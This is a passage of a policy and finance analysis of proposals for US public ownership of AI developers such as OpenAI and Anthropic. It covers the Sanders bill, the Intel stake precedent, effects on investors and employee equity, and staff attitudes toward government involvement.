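An independent manager, like the trustees who voted the AIG shares, could separate the roles further. The manager could decide alone when to vote or sell, and could refuse to discuss either with officials who review new models. Those officials could then no longer threaten to sell a company's shares if it resisted them. But the government would still gain when the shares rose. The president could also probably fire the members of a federal commission like the one in the Sanders bill, though private trustees might be harder to remove.

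Even without a trust, the government could ban officials from holding two roles like those Lutnick had in June 2026, when he was in charge of Anthropic's export controls and was helping to plan a public stake. If a different department held the shares, as in Norway, the official delaying a model would not also be responsible for the investment's returns, though both departments would still answer to the president.

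The Sanders bill would require published votes, which would help Congress and the press see how the government used its shares. But shareholders rarely vote on anything like a model's release date. The commission's separate yearly report on its work in the boardroom could not disclose important non-public information, which would probably rule out most details about unreleased models. Nearly all the reported pressure on behalf of Intel came through calls and meetings, so a public log of officials' contacts with the companies would reveal more than a list of votes.

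Altman has suggested moving part of the regulation to a US-led international forum that would set AI standards. Axios observes that this might let the government invest while playing a smaller role in regulation. The forum would reduce the conflict of interest only if countries without shares in the developers had a real say. Altman's company would benefit if the forum were weaker than the current process.

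State regulators would have less of a conflict of interest, because California and Delaware would own none of the shares in a federal fund. A federal stake in OpenAI would give California's attorney general little reason to drop the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. But it would give the federal government another reason to ask Congress to override state AI laws.

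## How investors and employees respond

A free government stake makes existing shareholders poorer unless it makes the company more valuable. If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake, the company's value would have to rise by about 5.3% for the other owners to be no worse off. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, that increase is $66 billion. If the government took 50%, the company would have to double in value.

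Federal contracts are one way to make up the $66 billion. In November, investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times its annual revenue. At that multiple, an extra $2.6 billion a year in federal revenue would be enough. But investors might value that revenue less highly, because a later administration could cancel the contracts. If they valued it like an ordinary contractor's, with a 20% profit margin and a price of 25 times profits, OpenAI would need about $13 billion a year, more than a quarter of its present revenue.

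### Intel's share price after the 2025 deal

Intel is the best test so far of how investors react to the US government as a shareholder. On 22 August 2025, the day the stake was announced, the government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion at the closing price, $1.9 billion more than it paid. Other shareholders bore that cost, but the share price still rose.

| Date | Event | Intel's share price |
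|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Trump demands that Intel's chief executive resign | Down about 3% |
| 14 August 2025 | Reports that the government might buy a stake | Up about 7% |
| 22 August 2025 | Intel and the government announce the deal | Up about 6%, to $24.80 |
| 25 August 2025 | First trading day after the announcement | Down about 1% |
| 18 September 2025 | Nvidia says it will invest $5 billion in Intel | Up about 23% |
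| July 2026 | Mallaby compares the price with its level at the time of the deal | Up almost 400% |

Intel's share-price gains on the two days of news about the stake were small compared with later gains. The early gains probably reflected some relief that a president who had just attacked Intel's chief executive was now investing in the company.

Mallaby attributes much of the later rise to the government's help in finding customers, and points out that Intel's shares rose far more than the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the chip industry. The timing fits this explanation, because investors could not have known in August 2025 how many executives Lutnick would call. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement in the September investment, which caused the largest jump in the table. Intel also cut costs, and by Mallaby's estimate had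 shed about 15% of its workforce since the deal.

When Intel announced the terms of the government's stake, it warned that investors, employees, customers, suppliers and foreign governments might react badly. This was a real concern because about three-quarters of its sales were outside the United States. Any loss of foreign customers was too small to stop the shares from rising. OpenAI and Anthropic might have more trouble with foreign customers, because a foreign ministry that uses ChatGPT or Claude sends it confidential documents, which buying a processor doesn't require.

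The rise in Intel's shares is also weak evidence of how much a healthy company would gain from a government stake. Intel was struggling in 2025, and investors had reason to value a partner that wanted to keep it in business. A company that can raise $11 billion in one funding round needs that help much less.

#### Lawsuits and the government's exit

Patterson expects lawsuits like the pending one against Intel if a transfer of AI shares hurts existing shareholders or lacks board approval. Intel's shareholders would struggle to show they are worse off, since their shares are now worth several times what they were. They could still argue they would be richer if Intel had charged the government the market price.

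Investors also have to consider what happens when the government sells. Patterson pointed out that a sale would send the opposite signal from the purchase and push the price down, which could lead to more lawsuits. Hillman, who tracks the deals, told her that officials spend most of their time choosing investments and very little planning how to exit them. He suggested that a fund holding many stakes could sell a few at a time without alarming the market. Investors would not have this worry if the fund had to keep its AI shares permanently.

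### Whether a stake would help OpenAI go public

Mallaby sees Altman's offer as a signal of government support and thinks it was aimed at OpenAI's planned IPO. Investors would pay more for the shares if they believed the government would act as OpenAI's "chief salesperson" and keep it afloat.

A signal is most convincing when the sender gives something up to send it. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so accepting them would show that OpenAI wanted government support, but not that the government was prepared to give any. Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf were better evidence of support, and officials can make such calls for companies in which the government owns no shares. Mallaby also doubts that it would matter much if OpenAI disappeared, because the United States has several leading AI developers. Investors who agree with him should not expect the government to make a great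 effort to save it.

Altman also asked every other leading developer to give up 5%, which would be strange if he wanted the government to favor OpenAI over Anthropic and Google. Patterson mentioned that Hillman had elsewhere described a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance than industrial policy, and that explanation fits the proposal better. A company that wants protection from officials loses nothing if its rivals have the same protection, and it gains if they have to give up the same share to get it.

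Whatever Altman intended, OpenAI has raised money without the signal of a government stake. Its valuation rose by 47% between March and November 2026 with no stake announced. But OpenAI had to lower the valuation it was seeking, so it may still want a stake to help it raise money.

### Reactions to the Sanders bill

David Sacks, who co-founded the firm Craft Ventures before he became Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known attack on the bill by a venture investor. He called the proposal a "stupidity tax," as Ma reported on 6 June. Venture investors would have a lot to lose, but his main public objection was to government power over AI. Sacks is also a political figure, so his reaction is weak evidence of what other venture investors think.

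Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI developers, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said he had been warning other executives about this for six months. He wanted companies to stop blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. A company that boasts of replacing two-thirds of its staff with AI may get a higher share price for a while, but it also gives voters a reason to support Sanders.

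Altman tried to negotiate with Sanders. According to Tech Brew's *The people's chatbot*, he asked to meet Sanders the week Sanders announced the plan, and reportedly said he couldn't support a 50% stake but would help promote the general idea.

Demand for Anthropic's shares suggests that few investors expect the bill to pass. Five months after Sanders introduced the bill, Anthropic sold shares in its IPO above the expected price range (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised about $6 billion more than SpaceX had in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares then rose 17% on a day when US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

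Investors may have feared the bill slightly without a visible effect on the price. If they thought there was a 2% chance that Congress would take half of Anthropic, they would pay about 1% less, which nobody could detect in a stock that moved 17% in a day. By comparison, Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% in October on news that its quarterly revenue had grown by only 45%.

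Sanders and Trump made their announcements within a few days of each other in June, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private then, so there were no public share prices to measure investors' reaction. If Congress took up the bill now, the change in Anthropic's share price that day would be the first direct measure of how much investors think a public stake would cost them.

### How investors treated earlier limits on their rights

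Investors already own shares in companies they can't control, and their behavior at OpenAI suggests that they care more about limits on their returns than about limits on their voting rights.

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for the money back if it didn't restructure within two years. The following spring, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control as part of the restructuring, but dropped this plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still paid in full. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors.

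OpenAI's investors might therefore accept a government board seat more readily than a large government shareholding. However, the Foundation's control has so far done investors little harm because most of its directors also run the company. Investors might object much more to directors who reported to the Commerce Department.

Investors could still turn against the Foundation's control. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of OpenAI's structure who would not be surprised if the company had trouble getting a reasonable valuation in its IPO and if it asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Investors could bring this about without a vote by offering less for the shares.

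#### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic made its investors accept more restrictions than OpenAI did. Its *Form S-1* described its governance as "novel" and said it would be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders hold more than half of the general vote. Such companies can skip some usual requirements, including a majority-independent board.

The section on risks fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found. Several of the warnings bear on public control:

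| Subject | What Anthropic or its observers said | What it could cost investors |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | It may use its powers against shareholders' economic interests | Directors may choose safety over profit |
| Public-benefit status | Axios expected some investors to discount the stock | A lower share price |
| Anthropic's views on safety | They could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation | Delays and legal costs |
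| The Pentagon dispute | It could harm Anthropic's reputation whoever wins in court | Customers may delay, leave or demand extra protection |
| Nationalization | Nolan lists it among the filing's political risks | Loss of control, and perhaps of the shares |

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) contains the warning about the trust, and *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) contains the one about political backlash. Before the filing appeared, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would also describe public hostility to AI and data centers as a key risk.

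The length of this list is a poor measure of how worried Anthropic is. Companies disclose risks partly because an investor who lost money can't easily sue over a danger the company described in advance. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

It is hard to tell whether the restrictions lowered the price of Anthropic's shares. Axios wrote in June that Anthropic's public-benefit status could matter more to investors than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Anthropic still sold its shares above the expected range, but there is no otherwise identical company without a trust to compare it with. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to those with one vote each, which gives a rough idea of what votes are worth in an ordinary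 technology company. But Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, so an ordinary vote has little influence. The small discount shows only that investors pay little for a vote that rarely decides anything, and they might be more concerned if the government replaced the people in control.

#### A hostile government as an investment risk

Anthropic is also a test of how much investors will pay for a company that the government is punishing. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. By November, after the export controls and the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon, its IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion.

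Anthropic's value might have risen further without these disputes, but they evidently didn't deter most investors. After the June controls, dozens of security executives also backed the company, saying in a letter that the ability that worried officials was normal in any model built to write secure code (Fortune (2026)). This evidence weakens the case for giving away 5% as insurance, at least for a company with fast-growing sales, though a weaker company might not survive the same treatment.

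Porcaro describes a more extreme danger, that the government might seize control of Anthropic cheaply. To gain control of a company, the government would normally have to pay for a majority of its shares. At Anthropic, it could instead take just the two special shares that together choose the board. Neither has any economic rights, so Porcaro thinks the compensation might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was then seeking.

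The other shareholders would keep their claim on Anthropic's profits, but officials would decide how hard the company pursued them. Those shareholders might have a weak case for compensation, because Anthropic had already told them that the trust could act against their interests. Porcaro admits that this legal theory is novel and that courts might view it skeptically. Even if the seizure succeeded, the engineers might leave, and Anthropic's main asset would then be much less valuable to the government.

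### Why shares matter to employees

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which lets a company that loses money compete for engineers against much richer ones. The shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years, which gives employees a reason to stay. At a private company, employees can generally turn their shares into cash only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in such a sale, at a valuation of $500 billion.

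A government stake would be a pay cut for employees paid partly in shares, unless it raised the share price. An OpenAI engineer with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if the company gave the government a newly issued 5% stake for nothing, and $1 million if the stake were 50%. OpenAI could make up the loss by giving the engineer more shares, but that would dilute its other owners' stakes.

#### The Sanders bill's charge on employee shares

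Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company would owe the public fund one new share for every employee share that vests.

Suppose a company has 900 shares and has promised an engineer another 100, which will vest next year. The company's value stays at $1 million.

| | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Existing owners' shares | 900 | 900 |
| Fund's shares from the initial tax | 0 | 900 |
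| Engineer's shares on vesting | 100 | 100 |
| Matching shares for the fund | 0 | 100 |
| Total shares | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Engineer's part of the company | 10% | 5% |
| Value of the engineer's shares | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Nearly all of the engineer's loss comes from the initial tax. If the bill taxed only the first 900 shares, the engineer would own 100 of 1,900 shares, worth about $52,600. The matching shares cost the engineer a further $2,600 and the existing owners, who hold nine times as much, about $23,700.

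The clause matters more when the company tries to restore the engineer's pay. The award would have to be 225 shares instead of 100 to be worth $100,000 again, and the fund would get another 225. The engineer would then own 10% of the company's 2,250 shares and the existing owners 40%. Paying the engineer would therefore take a fifth of the stake the initial tax had left the existing owners, compared with a tenth of their stake without the bill.

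Companies would look for ways around the tax. The bill defines an equity interest in a corporation as stock, so a cash bonus that rises and falls with the share price would apparently be exempt. Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, could afford such bonuses more easily than OpenAI. A company could also keep some of an employee's vesting shares and pay the employee's income tax in cash. If it kept 40 of 100 shares and delivered 60, it would seem to owe the fund only 60. The Treasury could try to close these gaps, because the bill lets it write regulations to carry out the tax.

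Small companies would find it easier to recruit. A start-up with less than $200 million of AI revenue would owe no tax, so it could give an engineer 1% of the company without issuing another 1% to the fund. It would lose this advantage if it grew large enough to owe the tax, and ambitious engineers usually hope for that kind of growth. Foreign developers could make similar offers and keep the advantage as they grew, which is a more serious problem for a government that wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

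### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

Employees can overrule a board even if they don't own enough shares to elect a director, as OpenAI's employees did when they helped reverse Altman's firing. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted to fire Altman as a director.

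The employees' threat to leave was convincing because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them and already had the right to use OpenAI's technology. If the board had refused to give in, it might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

The employees also had a financial reason to want the company back as it was. Before the firing, investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Some employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, because the board had barely explained its decision, or because nearly all their colleagues had signed. It is unclear from the letter which reason mattered most.

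A board with government directors would face the same threat of employees leaving if it made a decision that most of them hated, such as letting the military use a model without restrictions. The Sanders bill would weaken the threat by making the government half-owner of every large American AI developer, including Microsoft's AI business. Employees who left one company because of its government directors would find government directors at the other large developers too. They could still join a start-up, move abroad or stop working, and no commission could make them return. Losing a few hundred of them would be enough to matter, because the skills needed to train the most advanced models are rare.

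Staff could also help a government director. If the director were about to lose a vote to delay a dangerous model, safety researchers might change the result by publicly threatening to resign. But a government shouldn't count on this, because in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

### What employees have asked the government to do

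There is little direct evidence of what AI company employees think about public ownership or public board seats. Their most prominent statements and resignations in 2026 concerned safety and the speed of development. A remark by one of Anthropic's co-founders comes closest to supporting public ownership, but it was about a different subject.

In *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, Gioino (2026) described how the government could use the shares and board seats in Sanders's plan to block harmful decisions, and added that an Anthropic co-founder had argued for this at the Vatican. The co-founder, Chris Olah, spoke on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. In the published text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI developer, including Anthropic, works under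 commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wanted religious communities, scholars, governments and others to watch the companies closely and "tell the labs when we are failing." He did not mention shares, votes or board seats.

The speech contains an argument Sanders could use. If even well-meaning executives can't escape these pressures, outsiders may need some power over the companies as well as the freedom to criticize them. But a government that owned shares would be partly subject to the same incentives that worry Olah.

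Another co-founder, Jack Clark, preferred regulation. In *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, Clark compared AI with oil, for which society developed rules so that people "didn't have to worry about the personalities of the people leading the companies." Sanders and Altman instead took Alaska's oil fund as their model. Anthropic went further than either co-founder in its June policy paper, which discussed a national fund with stakes in AI. But the company declined to comment when Reuters asked in July whether the government might take a stake in Anthropic (Freifeld and Alper).

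In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives," and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The resignation came two months before Anthropic's IPO, which suggests that some staff will leave for reasons other than pay. It is not evidence of whether they would stay at a company that the government partly owned.

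AI company employees made their clearest collective request in July, when more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the letter as a sign that people across the competing companies increasingly shared Anthropic's fear that AI was moving too fast to control. The signatories were self-selected and may not represent their colleagues, but the letter shows that many insiders want the government more involved.

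These employees want government involvement because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not do most of what pacing requires unless the whole industry did. A 5% stake would not give the government enough votes to slow any of the companies. The Sanders bill would, but its ban on coordinating competitors could stop the commission from using those votes for the joint slowdown that many of these employees might want.
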